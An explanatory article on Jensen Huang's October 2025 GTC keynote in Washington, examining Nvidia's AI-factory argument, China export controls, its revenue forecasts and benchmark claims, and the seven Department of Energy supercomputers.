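# Jensen Huang's GTC Washington, D.C. keynote on American AI infrastructure (October 2025)

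## The event and its political setting

On 28 October 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, gave the keynote at the company's conference in Washington, D.C. He argued that the United States needs a new kind of data center, which he calls an AI factory, and announced seven supercomputers for the Department of Energy. He also thanked President Donald Trump for his energy policy, saying the industry could have been in trouble without it. The speech was partly a product launch and partly an appeal to a government that was then weighing which chips Nvidia could sell in China.

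### Nvidia and its chips

Huang, an immigrant to the United States, co-founded Nvidia in 1993. Its main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU). An ordinary processor (CPU) carries out a program's instructions more or less one after another, while a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Video games require this kind of calculation, and for years Nvidia relied on the games market to survive. Training and running AI models also require it, because both consist largely of multiplying very large tables of numbers. The day after the speech, Nvidia became the first company with a market value of $5 trillion.

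That position also depends on Nvidia's software. Huang told his audience that a program written for a CPU runs slower when it is simply moved onto a GPU. Programmers have to rework the underlying algorithm, and Nvidia has spent nearly thirty years developing software for this: the CUDA programming system and some 350 libraries built on it, each for a particular kind of job, such as medical imaging or chip manufacture. Huang called this software "the treasure of our company".

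Nvidia names its generations of data-center GPUs after scientists. At the time of the speech, Hopper was the older generation and Blackwell was the one shipping. Rubin, the next generation, was still in the laboratory, but Huang showed the hardware on stage and expected production to start in about a year, perhaps slightly sooner. The flagship Blackwell product is the NVL72, a rack of 72 GPU packages linked to work as one computer. Each package contains two GPUs, and Huang sometimes counted packages and sometimes individual GPUs, so his sales figures can be misread. The H20, the chip at the center of the dispute over China, is a less powerful version of Hopper.

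### The conference and the keynote

GTC stands for GPU Technology Conference. Nvidia started it in 2009, as Huang recalled in Nvidia's *The Intelligent Industrial Revolution*, and usually holds it in San Jose, California, where it is nicknamed the "Super Bowl of AI". Nvidia had already run a smaller "GTC DC" in Washington in the 2010s, though Axios' *Nvidia's D.C. moment* (2025) and most of the press billed the October 2025 event as the company's first developers' conference in the capital. Robbins, in *AI Goes to Washington*, expected some 3,000 people at the November 2019 edition, where the keynote speaker was Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president who invented CUDA. In 2025 Huang, the chief executive, gave the keynote himself and used it to make the company's biggest announcements.

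The conference ran from 27 to 29 October at the Walter E. Washington Convention Center, with the keynote at noon on Tuesday. BNN Bloomberg (2025) took the choice of city as a sign that Nvidia wanted work from the government and the contractors around it. According to Quartz, Huang told reporters that he had scheduled GTC in Washington so that the president could attend. Trump could not attend because he was touring Asia that week. Combs reported in *Nvidia hosts AI event in Washington, highlighting Trump administration's key role* that the two men had originally planned to meet in Washington and would now meet on Wednesday, probably in South Korea.

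The keynote opened with a film about American invention, which included images of Benjamin Franklin, Thomas Edison, the Wright brothers and Steve Jobs, and a soundbite from Trump (The National, 2026). The narration traced a line from the transistor through IBM, Intel and Apple to Nvidia's GPUs, and compared the present to the Apollo program. Huang then argued that ordinary processors have reached their limits because, although engineers can still fit more transistors on a chip, each new generation brings much smaller gains in speed and power. He turned next to telecommunications and announced a partnership with the Finnish company Nokia on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. He then presented a system for connecting GPUs to quantum computers, followed by the seven supercomputers.

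Huang spent the longest part of the speech explaining what AI is, why he regards it as labor rather than a tool, and why he thinks of the data centers that run it as factories. He then discussed Blackwell and its order book, showed a second film about making the chips in the United States, and presented Rubin and a blueprint for designing entire data centers. Next he covered open models (AI models that anyone may download and adapt) and partnerships with software firms, including Palantir, before finishing with robots and self-driving cars. He closed by thanking the audience "for your service and making America great again". He also said he hoped to bring the conference back every year, and Nvidia scheduled the next Washington edition for 30 November to 3 December 2026.

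### Keynote, briefing and press releases

Reports of what Huang said that day draw on his keynote, a question-and-answer briefing with reporters and analysts, and Nvidia's press releases. In the keynote, he mentioned China only to note that a sales figure excluded it. He argued for selling chips to China at the briefing, where he brought Energy Secretary Chris Wright on stage as a surprise guest, as theCUBE Research's *GTC DC 2025 AMA* (2025) recounted. The stories about Trump telephoning late at night also come from the briefing.

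The press releases supply most of the specifications. On stage, Huang announced the seven supercomputers in one sentence, then praised Wright. He gave no name, site or chip count for any of the machines. FedScoop's *Nvidia, Oracle to build Energy Department's largest AI supercomputer* (2025) took such details from a release. The same article quotes Huang on "our nation's ability to scale AI infrastructure", a phrase that is not in the keynote transcript and sounds much more like press-office writing than his rambling stage manner.

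Reporters also disagree about when the briefing took place. Quartz reported that Huang talked to the press for nearly an hour and gave his keynote "later", and a photo caption in the article by Combs describes him as speaking to the media before the address. But FedScoop put the briefing "later at the conference", TVBS News' *NVIDIA CEO hints at busy schedule, avoids Xi meeting talk* (2025) had him speaking to the press after the keynote, and Axios' *Trump looms large over Nvidia conference* described the supercomputer announcement as having come "earlier in the day". It seems more likely, though not certain, that the briefing was in the afternoon, after the keynote. Huang appeared that morning on a "pregame" show that Nvidia streamed from 8:30, which could explain the photo caption. But it does not explain the account in Quartz, whose reporter was evidently in the room, and companies do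 sometimes brief the press on news they have yet to announce.

The exact wording of the speech is also hard to establish. The full transcript, which Investing.com published as *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), is machine-generated. It has "gray" for Nvidia's Grace processor, "Clyde" for the AI model Claude and "Justin Hodar" for Nokia's chief executive, Justin Hotard. The live blog that Nvidia kept during the conference reads better but also has faults. It presents "Made in America, made for the world" as Huang's conclusion, but in the transcript the narrator of the film about chip manufacture says those words, well before the end. The value of the robot company Figure AI is almost $40 billion in the transcript and almost $4 billion in the blog. The video is a safer source for close quotation. Another transcript that circulates under the October date, Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen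 Huang* (2025), is of a different speech, which Huang gave in San Jose in March.

### Huang and the administration

By October Huang had spent most of the year cultivating the White House. He met Trump there at the end of January, about a week after the president announced a $100 billion investment in AI infrastructure by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Fortune (2025) reported that the investment might grow to $500 billion. In April he stood beside Trump at a White House event on investing in America.

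The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. The plan treats AI as a race that the United States must win, and calls for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centers and power supply, and the export of American AI systems to allies. Trump signed an executive order the same day to speed up federal permits for large data centers, and another to promote those exports. Huang spoke at the Washington summit where Trump presented the plan, and strongly endorsed it. Nvidia announced the Washington GTC soon afterwards, as The National (2025) reported in early August. Much of what Huang asked for in October was therefore already government policy.

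Huang's influence extended beyond chips. The week before the keynote, Trump dropped a plan to send federal agents into San Francisco, and The Nightly reported that Trump cited a phone call from Huang as key to the decision. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University told Combs that technology companies first ignored Washington, then asked it to leave them alone, and have now arrived at "we'd love to help, here's what you can do for us".

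Trump had demolished the East Wing of the White House to build a ballroom, at an estimated cost of $300 million, and was raising the money from private donors. At the briefing, Huang said he was "incredibly proud and delighted to help contribute in a small way". It is less clear whether the money came from him or from Nvidia. NOTUS's *Nvidia CEO Confirms He's Helping to Fund Trump's Ballroom* interpreted this as a contribution by the company and cited a CBS News report that put Nvidia among 37 donors. Reuters' *Nvidia's Huang joins tech titans funding Trump's ballroom* (2025) described a donation by Huang and noted that Nvidia was missing from the list the White House had made public. According to Fortune, the White House did not disclose the size of every gift.

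### Chip exports to China up to the speech

Nvidia most wanted this relationship to give it room to sell in China. Export controls require companies to get a government licence before shipping certain goods abroad, and the Commerce Department writes and enforces the controls on advanced chips. The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022, citing national security, and tightened them a year later. Nvidia responded by designing the H20 chip to stay within the limits. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the same administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted chip sales to most of the world. Trump's officials scrapped it in May, before companies had to comply.

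The Trump administration had meanwhile gone further than Biden in restricting chip sales to China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too, and sales stopped. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Makes His Case for China Trade* connected the move with the shock of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that had rivaled the best American ones despite running on cheaper chips. Sternlicht (2025), in *Nvidia's CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion*, reported that Nvidia expected to lose $10.5 billion in revenue in half a year, on top of a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock. Huang told investors that the policy was based on the assumption that China could not make its own AI chips, which he called "clearly wrong". He did not mention Trump in this criticism, but praised him by name a few minutes later for his "bold vision" for manufacturing.

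The reversal came in July, when Huang met Trump and Nvidia then announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Asked by reporters whether he had swayed the president, Huang said, "I don't think I changed his mind" (Fortune, 2025). Gizmodo gave more credit to his months of lobbying. The timing makes that plausible but does not prove that lobbying moved Trump.

In August it emerged that the administration would grant the licences to Nvidia and its competitor AMD in exchange for 15% of the revenue from the Chinese sales. The arrangement was odd, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and it still had no legal form when Huang spoke. When a reporter at the briefing asked whether it was constitutional, Huang replied that the government would first have to create a regulation enabling Nvidia to pay. Until then, he said, "we don't really have to confront it".

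Huang did not have to confront it because the Chinese government had itself closed the market by then. Its regulators had reportedly told domestic technology companies not to buy the chips that Nvidia designed to satisfy the American rules. Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, reported on 19 October that Huang now put the company's share there at zero. Nvidia had not applied for American licences for its newest chips. Nellis, Alper and Bajwa (2025), in *Nvidia will build AI supercomputers for US Energy Department*, reported that Huang said at the briefing that the Chinese authorities had made clear that they "don't want Nvidia to be there right now".

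The chips had also become part of a wider trade dispute between the United States and China. China had strictly limited its exports of rare earths, the metals that much advanced technology depends on, and Trump had responded with an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. He was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 30 October, two days after the keynote. Semafor's *Nvidia hosts major DC event in bid to court Trump* (2025) reported on the morning of the speech that American officials were still considering whether to let Nvidia sell its most advanced chips to China.

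## The economic argument for AI factories

Huang's argument for AI factories began with a claim about what AI is and ended with a forecast of half a trillion dollars in sales. The argument did not depend on sales to China.

### From tools to tokens

Spreadsheets, word processors and web browsers are tools, Huang said, according to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October*. The market for such tools is worth about $1 trillion, while the world economy is worth about $100 trillion. "AI is not a tool. AI is work," he said, because an AI system can use the tools itself. His examples were Cursor, an AI programming assistant that uses a code editor, and the robotaxi, in which an AI chauffeur uses the car. If AI performs work, its market is the whole economy. Huang added that the economy is badly short of labor.

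The distinction is not entirely clear. Huang said he knows that Excel is a tool because people use it, and by that test Cursor is a tool too. He gave better evidence that customers will pay for AI. Nvidia buys Cursor for every software engineer, he said, because it makes an employee who costs several hundred thousand dollars far more productive. Still, the licence costs a small fraction of the salary. The $100 trillion measures the economic activity that AI might affect, and AI companies could earn little even if they affect much of it.

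AI needs much more computing than older software did. Huang said Excel needs so little computation that chips account for only about 5% of the IT industry. An AI model reads and writes tokens, which are numbers that stand for fragments of text or for pieces of an image, a protein or a robot's movement. It can't make these tokens in advance and store them, because it has to process the context of each new request, such as a different question or a new view of the road. Huang therefore calls a data center that only produces tokens an AI factory. It uses electricity to make tokens, and its owner wants them to be valuable and to be produced quickly and cheaply.

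### The two exponentials

Huang described three stages at which more computing makes a model better. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of human writing, which he compared to preschool. Post-training teaches it skills, such as breaking a mathematics problem into steps, and he said this uses even more computing. The last stage is "thinking", when a finished model works through a problem at length before it answers. This happens during inference, the everyday running of the model, so every question requires more computing. Huang said people used to tell him that inference was easy, but he disagreed because it involves thinking, which is hard.

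The growth in computing per answer is the first of what Huang called "two exponentials". The second is growth in use. Smarter models attract more people, and he said that over the previous year the models had become good enough for people to pay for them. The two multiply each other. At the next San Jose conference, in March 2026, he said that computing per task had risen about 10,000 times in two years and usage perhaps 100 times, so demand had risen a million times (Nvidia, 2026). He gave no measurement for either factor and described the result as a feeling that everyone in the industry shares. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to January 2026 was 73% higher than a year earlier, so more efficient chips and software would have to account for most of a millionfold rise, unless most of the demand went unmet.

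Huang expects profit from paying users to fund more computing, which will make the models smarter and attract more users, repeating the cycle. The one condition he acknowledged is that the cost of a token must keep falling steeply. He did not discuss whether the profits were yet large enough to pay for the data centers, and much of the later dispute was about that.

### Designing the whole machine

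Huang argued that better chips alone will not cut costs fast enough. A chip designer can add perhaps 50% more transistors every couple of years, and he dismissed such gains as "percentages, not exponentials", although a steady percentage gain is also exponential, just slower. His answer is "extreme co-design", in which Nvidia develops the chips, the rack, the networks and the software together. One network connects the racks in a building, and another connects the buildings. Huang said no other company designs all of this from scratch, though Google also designs its own AI chips, models and data centers.

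His worked example was the "mixture of experts", the design behind most leading models. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and activates only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in a layer and uses eight at a time. In an older Nvidia server, fast links join only eight GPUs, so each GPU has to hold 32 experts. An NVL72 rack joins 72 GPU packages, so each holds an average of 3.6 experts, which Huang rounded to four. Nvidia's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism* uses 64 of the 72, so each holds exactly four.

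Having fewer experts on each GPU helps because inference is often limited by memory rather than arithmetic. Before a GPU can apply an expert, it must fetch that expert's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, from its memory. When many people use the model at once, their tokens are routed to nearly every expert, so a GPU with 32 experts has to fetch 32 sets of parameters at each layer, compared with four sets for a GPU with four experts. Each expert also receives tokens from a larger pool of users, so the GPU does more work per fetch. The drawback is that tokens must travel to their experts and back at every layer. On the older H200 servers, according to Nvidia's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models*, spreading experts across more than eight GPUs sends this traffic over a slower network, which limits the gain. The links inside an NVL72 can carry 130 terabytes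 a second.

Huang said the rack delivers ten times the performance per GPU with only twice the transistors. Spreading experts across more GPUs explains only part of that gain. In Nvidia's comparison, output per GPU was up to 1.8 times higher with experts spread over 32 GPUs than over eight. The rest has to come from other changes, including faster memory, a more compact 4-bit number format and software that processes prompts on one set of GPUs and generates answers on another.

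### The benchmark behind "10 times"

Huang cited SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, for the tenfold figure. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced the firm's new benchmark on 9 October. The benchmark runs three open models every night on seven kinds of chip. It gives no single score, because an operator has to trade total output against the speed that each user sees. *InferenceMAX™* compares a bus with a Ferrari, which may cost about the same to own, but the bus spreads that cost over dozens of passengers. Similarly, an AI server that handles many users at once makes cheap tokens but delivers them slowly to each user.

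Nvidia's advantage therefore depends on the speed at which one measures it. Huang compared the NVL72 with the H200, the best of the older Hopper chips, but did not say at what speed. These are the main results for DeepSeek-R1 from October 2025, including Nvidia's own reading of the data:

| Speed per user | Measure | Result for the NVL72 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens a second | Output per megawatt | About 8 times the H200 | Chen and colleagues |
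| About 35 tokens a second | Cost per token, 8-bit numbers | 4 times better than any other system | Chen and colleagues |
| About 75 tokens a second | Cost per token | 15 times better than the H200 ($0.10 against $1.56 per million) | Nvidia |
| Above 90 tokens a second | Cost per token, 4-bit numbers | Worse than an eight-GPU Blackwell server | Chen and colleagues |

"10 times" is a fair middle value, though some of the test conditions favored the new machine. In the eightfold result, the H200 ran as a single eight-GPU server using 8-bit numbers, while the NVL72 used 4-bit numbers. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the older servers would also gain from spreading a model's experts over several machines, but cited tests in which the NVL72 still beat Hopper when both systems spread their experts this way.

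The data did not fully support Huang's claim to the lowest-cost tokens in the world. He called the H200 the world's second-best GPU and said that about 90% of the GPUs one could benchmark were Nvidia's, but SemiAnalysis had tested four chips from Nvidia and three from AMD. On a smaller open model from OpenAI, AMD's newest chip summarized text more cheaply than Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, at speeds up to 225 tokens a second per user. The benchmark did not yet include the TPU or Trainium, chips that Google and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, design for themselves. Cost also depends heavily on what Nvidia chooses to charge. Chen and colleagues put electricity and rented space at under 20% of the total cost and attributed the largest share to the chip makers' profit margins.

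Later tests widened the gap at moderate speeds. LMSYS (2026), which hosts the SGLang inference software, reported that new software had raised the output of the same Blackwell racks by up to eight times in under four months. In the 2026 edition of the benchmark, SemiAnalysis measured up to 55 times the performance of an H100, the original Hopper chip, at 75 tokens a second. But the ranking reverses at 200 tokens a second. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* listed the first-generation NVL72 at $5.92 per million tokens on a newer DeepSeek model, almost three times the cost of the eight-GPU Blackwell server.

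### A one-gigawatt factory

Huang worked out the size of a future AI factory on stage. Sixteen racks hold 1,152 GPU packages, and a one-gigawatt site would have 500 such groups, or about 8,000 racks. That makes 576,000 packages, or 1.15 million GPUs if one counts both GPUs in each package. A gigawatt divided by 8,000 is 125 kilowatts per rack. If the gigawatt is the supply to the whole site, each rack gets less than that, because some of the power goes to cooling and electrical losses.

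The fixed supply of power is central to Nvidia's case for expensive chips. In March 2026, Huang put the cost of a gigawatt site without computers at about $40 billion, spread over 15 years. Because the site's power is limited to one gigawatt, its revenue depends on how many tokens it can produce with that power, so Huang argued that a rival's inferior chip would be too expensive even if it were free.

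Huang also presented Omniverse DSX, Nvidia's blueprint for designing and running gigawatt sites with a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of the whole facility. The engineering firm Jacobs arranges the racks to get the most tokens out of the available power. Equipment makers such as Siemens and Schneider Electric supply digital models of their products, and engineers use them to simulate heat and electrical loads before construction begins. Bechtel and Vertiv deliver modules ready to plug in. Once the site is running, AI agents from Phaidra and Emerald AI use the twin to adjust its power consumption and ease the strain on the grid.

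In the film that introduced DSX, Nvidia promised billions of dollars in extra revenue a year for a one-gigawatt site but did not show the calculation. DSX was also less finished than it looked in the film. Nvidia (2025) wrote in its press release that it and its partners were still developing the blueprint, with a research center in Virginia as the testing ground.

### The half-trillion forecast

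Huang then showed a slide on Nvidia's own business and said that the company could see half a trillion dollars of "cumulative Blackwell and early ramps of Rubin through 2026", excluding China. Moments later he said that Nvidia had already shipped six million Blackwells and that there was $500 billion in "the next five quarters". The two statements conflict. If the full $500 billion was still to come, Nvidia would have to sell about $100 billion a quarter, roughly twice the $51.2 billion it reported for its data-center business in the quarter that had just ended.

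Two days later, S&P Global (2025) interpreted the figure as cumulative, and Nvidia confirmed this. According to Wccftech, the company said the figure covered all shipments over 2025 and 2026, including networking equipment. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told analysts in November that it covered the period "from the start of this year through the end of calendar year 2026", as quoted in GamesBeat's *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026*.

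The same slide compared 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs with four million Hopper GPUs over Hopper's whole life. Huang called this five times the growth rate, but it is a ratio of volumes. The 20 million figure also counts two GPUs in each Blackwell package, while a Hopper package has only one. In packages, the comparison is ten million to four million, or 2.5 times. SemiAnalysis had already listed counting each GPU in a package separately among the rules of "Jensen math". This method has some basis as a measure of silicon, since Huang said a Blackwell package has about twice the transistors of its predecessor. But Nvidia sells packages, so the lower figure better measures how many more products it expected to sell.

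Nvidia's results since then allow a rough check. The figure for April 2026 follows from the growth rate that Nvidia (2026) gave for the next quarter, and the last row is the company's forecast:

| Quarter ending | Total revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 57.0 |
| January 2026 | 68.1 |
| April 2026 | about 81.5 |
| July 2026 | 96.2 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 |
| January 2027 | about 130 |

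Nvidia reported on 17 November 2026 that revenue in its latest quarter was 103% higher than a year earlier, with $107.6 billion coming from data centers. Over the four quarters after the speech, the company took in about $362 billion, roughly $330 billion of it from data centers. Data centers brought in another $92 billion in the six months before that. If Nvidia meets its forecast, its data-center revenue since May 2025 will pass $500 billion around the end of December 2026. That total includes some older Hopper chips but leaves out the Blackwells sold in early 2025, so Huang's cumulative forecast looks sound. He would not be far off even on the bolder reading, which counts only the five quarters after the speech. Those quarters should bring in about $490 billion, roughly $450 billion of it from data centers.

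In March 2026 Huang recalled the $500 billion and said he now saw at least $1 trillion through 2027. In August Nvidia gave its first forecast for a full year ahead, the year ending in January 2028, and in November it raised the expected growth for that year to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Nvidia's commitments to suppliers also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and it will owe that money even if customers stop buying.

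### Circular financing and returns

Investors liked the speech, and Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion the next day. But there were doubts about where its customers' money came from. Nvidia had recently said it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would in turn buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, GamesBeat reported that November. The chips and the revenue in such a deal are real, but the seller has paid for part of the demand. If the customer then fails to earn enough from its tokens, Nvidia loses both sales and the value of its investment.

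The sums grew over the following year. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 Nvidia had announced investments of nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs and was backing $3.5 billion of lease obligations for its cloud partners. It was also working with financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure. Constellation Research's *Nvidia projects $432 billion annual revenue run rate on Q2 surge* described Nvidia's commitments as a "funding backstop" and compared the company to a football manager who pushes salary costs into later years.

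Kress replied that the investments would earn excellent returns and that "our risk is limited". She expected the AI labs to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the next year, and said that other customers could use the same equipment if a lab changed its plans. The size of the direct investments partly supports her, since even if all $50 billion came back as orders, that would equal about 14% of the past four quarters' revenue. The $500 billion financing plan is a stronger reason for concern. It is larger than a year of Nvidia's sales, and a business that funded its growth from profit, as in Huang's virtuous cycle, would not need it.

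How much the buyers will earn is also uncertain. In October 2025 Nvidia advertised that $5 million spent on an NVL72 system would generate $75 million in token revenue, which it called a 15-fold return. This return is based on revenue rather than profit, and it depends on token prices not falling much, even though Nvidia says the cost of producing tokens falls tenfold or more in one hardware generation. If competing operators pass on the savings, most of the gain will go to their customers.

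Huang made a similar calculation in March 2026. He divided a gigawatt among four classes of service, from free to premium, and concluded that Blackwell would earn five times as much as Hopper, and Rubin five times as much as Blackwell. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, objected that such calculations omit running costs, but he thought these were small, at about $850 million a year for a gigawatt of electricity, and was more concerned about depreciation. He cited an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing time falls by 70–80% in two years, so an owner can expect the promised revenue for only about a year. Delays are therefore expensive. Microsoft had its first NVL72 running in October 2024, but OpenAI released no model trained on such machines until more than a year later. Operators who serve existing models, rather than train new ones, can start earning much sooner.

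Huang replies that old GPUs keep their value because they run many kinds of software and Nvidia keeps improving it. In March he said that cloud prices for Ampere, a generation about six years old, were rising. If so, demand was strong enough to keep even slow chips busy. In a glut, demand would no longer be that strong, and owners of old machines would have to compete with Rubin on cost per token. Huang had also said in Washington that companies are moving ordinary data processing from CPUs to GPUs "irrespective of AI", so the machines would have other work. He did not say how much of the spending that work could justify.

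Nvidia's shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that they closed at $125.53 on 20 November, down 14% in a day, and that the company had lost about $2.7 trillion in value since its October peak. At that price Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion, some 40% less than on the day after the Washington speech, although its quarterly revenue had doubled.

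Doubts about AI factories explain at most part of the fall. The immediate cause that day was a report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, was examining Nvidia's accounting. The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) reported that the inquiry was in its early stages, and many such inquiries end without action. Huang had also resigned as chief executive earlier in the month, though the board reinstated him on 23 November. But the shares had by then fallen for seven weeks in a row, so the decline began well before either event. Reuters attributed a sharp drop in technology shares on 5 November partly to worries about how companies would finance their AI spending and what they would earn from it.

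## Supercomputers, manufacturing, energy and 6G as national policy

Private companies account for most of the sales that Huang forecast, but in Washington he also presented Nvidia as a supplier of national infrastructure. The most concrete part of his case was the seven supercomputers for the Department of Energy, whose 17 national laboratories work on subjects from fusion to nuclear weapons and already house some of the world's largest computers.

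### Seven machines at two laboratories

Five of the machines are for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and two are for Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Some reports confused this, including Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*, which listed all seven at Argonne and then only five there in the next sentence. The table shows the plans Nvidia announced in October 2025. The details of Tara, Minerva and Janus come from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*.

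| Machine | Laboratory | Size | Builder | Purpose | Promised date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Blackwell GPUs | Oracle, Nvidia | Training large AI models for open science | None |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Blackwell GPUs | Oracle, Nvidia | Same as Solstice | First half of 2026 |
| Tara | Argonne | Not given | Nvidia | Inference combined with simulation | None |
| Minerva | Argonne | Not given | World Wide Technology, Nvidia | Inference for open science | None |
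| Janus | Argonne | Not given | Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Nvidia | Training people in AI and supercomputing | None |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Not given (Rubin chips) | HPE | Classified work for the nuclear weapons agency | Late 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Not given (Rubin chips) | HPE | Unclassified research | None |

The machines have little in common beyond Nvidia's chips. Solstice would be the largest AI supercomputer in the department's laboratories, and Janus is for training a workforce. Only Solstice and Equinox came from the new arrangement with Oracle. Argonne was acquiring Tara, Minerva and Janus through an existing partnership, and Mission is the fifth in a series of supercomputers for an established weapons-simulation program.

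### Who pays and who gets the computing time

Ordinarily the government buys a supercomputer and allots time on it to researchers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes a new model of "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry". A company pays part of the cost and gets part of the machine's time, and the department expects to have the computer sooner. At Argonne, Oracle also agreed to give scientists immediate access to Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in its cloud while they waited for Equinox and then Solstice.

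The department did not say how large anyone's share would be. Marshall (2025) reported in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* that the department gave no cost for the project and no delivery date for Solstice, and did not answer questions from E&E News. The department also did not say who would own the machines. Oracle mainly rents out computing and keeps control of the cloud hardware it installs on customers' premises, so Tom's Hardware wondered whether it would also manage the Argonne systems. Argonne plans to put Equinox in its existing computing facility, but Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* gives Solstice's location only as the laboratory's campus.

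Nvidia put Solstice's power at 200 megawatts, a fifth of Huang's gigawatt factory. At his figure of $40 billion for a gigawatt site without computers, Solstice's site would cost about $8 billion before any computers were installed. By July 2026, the White House had announced a little over $5 billion in federal commitments for the department's entire AI-for-science program, the Genesis Mission. Private funders will therefore probably have to pay for much of Solstice, and they will want computing time in return.

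Lux, a machine from Nvidia's competitor AMD at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, better illustrates how such sharing can work. The department announced it the day before Huang's keynote. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called it "the first example of a new commonsense approach to computing partnerships", FedScoop reported. He used nearly the same words about Argonne a day later. Lux is part of a $1 billion deal that also includes a later machine, Discovery, according to Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*.

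The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility runs Lux for the department and has published the terms for using it. AMD and the government both invest in the machine, which offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is a server with eight GPUs. Half of those hours go to the Genesis Mission, and the other half are for paying customers, public or private, and for AMD's own development and testing. Customers must buy at least 175,000 node-hours every six months, so five customers buying the minimum would fill the second half. If Solstice followed the same pattern, industry would get the equivalent of 50,000 GPUs at a federal laboratory.

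### What "2,200 exaflops" measures

Nvidia said Solstice and Equinox would together deliver 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, so this comes to 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations per second, for each of the 110,000 GPUs. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the calculations. A chip can do far more calculations per second on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values, than on 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Each 4-bit calculation needs less circuitry and less data from memory.

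AI models tolerate such coarse numbers surprisingly well, but simulations often do not, because rounding errors can build up over what may be millions of steps. The TOP500, the usual ranking of supercomputers, therefore uses a test with 64-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware identified Nvidia's 2,200 exaflops as a 4-bit figure. The department's El Capitan has a theoretical peak of about 2.7 exaflops at 64 bits, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*. Because the precisions differ, the roughly 800-fold gap between these figures does not show how much faster the Argonne pair is. HotHardware still had little doubt that Solstice would beat El Capitan at AI work.

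Lux shows how large the effect of precision can be, since Oak Ridge gives its speed in several formats:

| Calculation | Speed of Lux (exaflops) |
|---|---|
| 4-bit, for AI inference | 40 |
| 8-bit, for AI training | 20 |
| 64-bit, theoretical peak | 0.317 |
| 64-bit, measured for the TOP500 | 0.221 |

The top figure is about 180 times the bottom one, which put Lux in 14th place when it entered the TOP500. The ratio varies between chips, so it can't be used to convert Nvidia's number.

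Nvidia probably counted each two-GPU package as one GPU in its total of 100,000 for Solstice at Argonne, whereas Huang's sales slide counted the GPUs individually. Solstice's 200 megawatts allow 2 kilowatts for each of the 100,000. That is close to the figure in Huang's gigawatt example, which allowed about 1.7 kilowatts per package, or half that per individual GPU.

In May 2026 Nvidia's Ian Buck gave a higher figure, saying that Solstice would reach 5,000 exaflops with 100,000 Rubin-generation GPUs, or 50 petaflops each. He called this five times the combined performance of the TOP500 list, according to Nvidia's *Powering the Next American Century*. That would put the whole list at 1,000 exaflops, which at 64-bit precision would take more than 360 machines the size of El Capitan. Buck must have either counted the older machines at low precision too or compared a low-precision figure with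 a 64-bit one.

### The machines by December 2026

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, a few weeks after the keynote. The mission is meant to connect the Department of Energy's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform for AI research. Solstice and Equinox became Genesis Mission machines. Burt (2026) reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that the mission's consortium had more than 340 members and that the department had chosen a first group of 278 projects.

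Equinox was due first, and Nvidia (2025) expected it to be available in the first half of 2026. The department said that construction would begin immediately. In May 2026 Nvidia wrote that Equinox was "being stood up now". But in late June Argonne still described both systems as "in the planning stages", and in early July the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* described them as "still in early stages of development". Argonne may have written these pages before May, but a laboratory would normally want to announce the arrival of 10,000 GPUs. In August Nvidia wrote only that it, Oracle and the department "are building" the Argonne systems.

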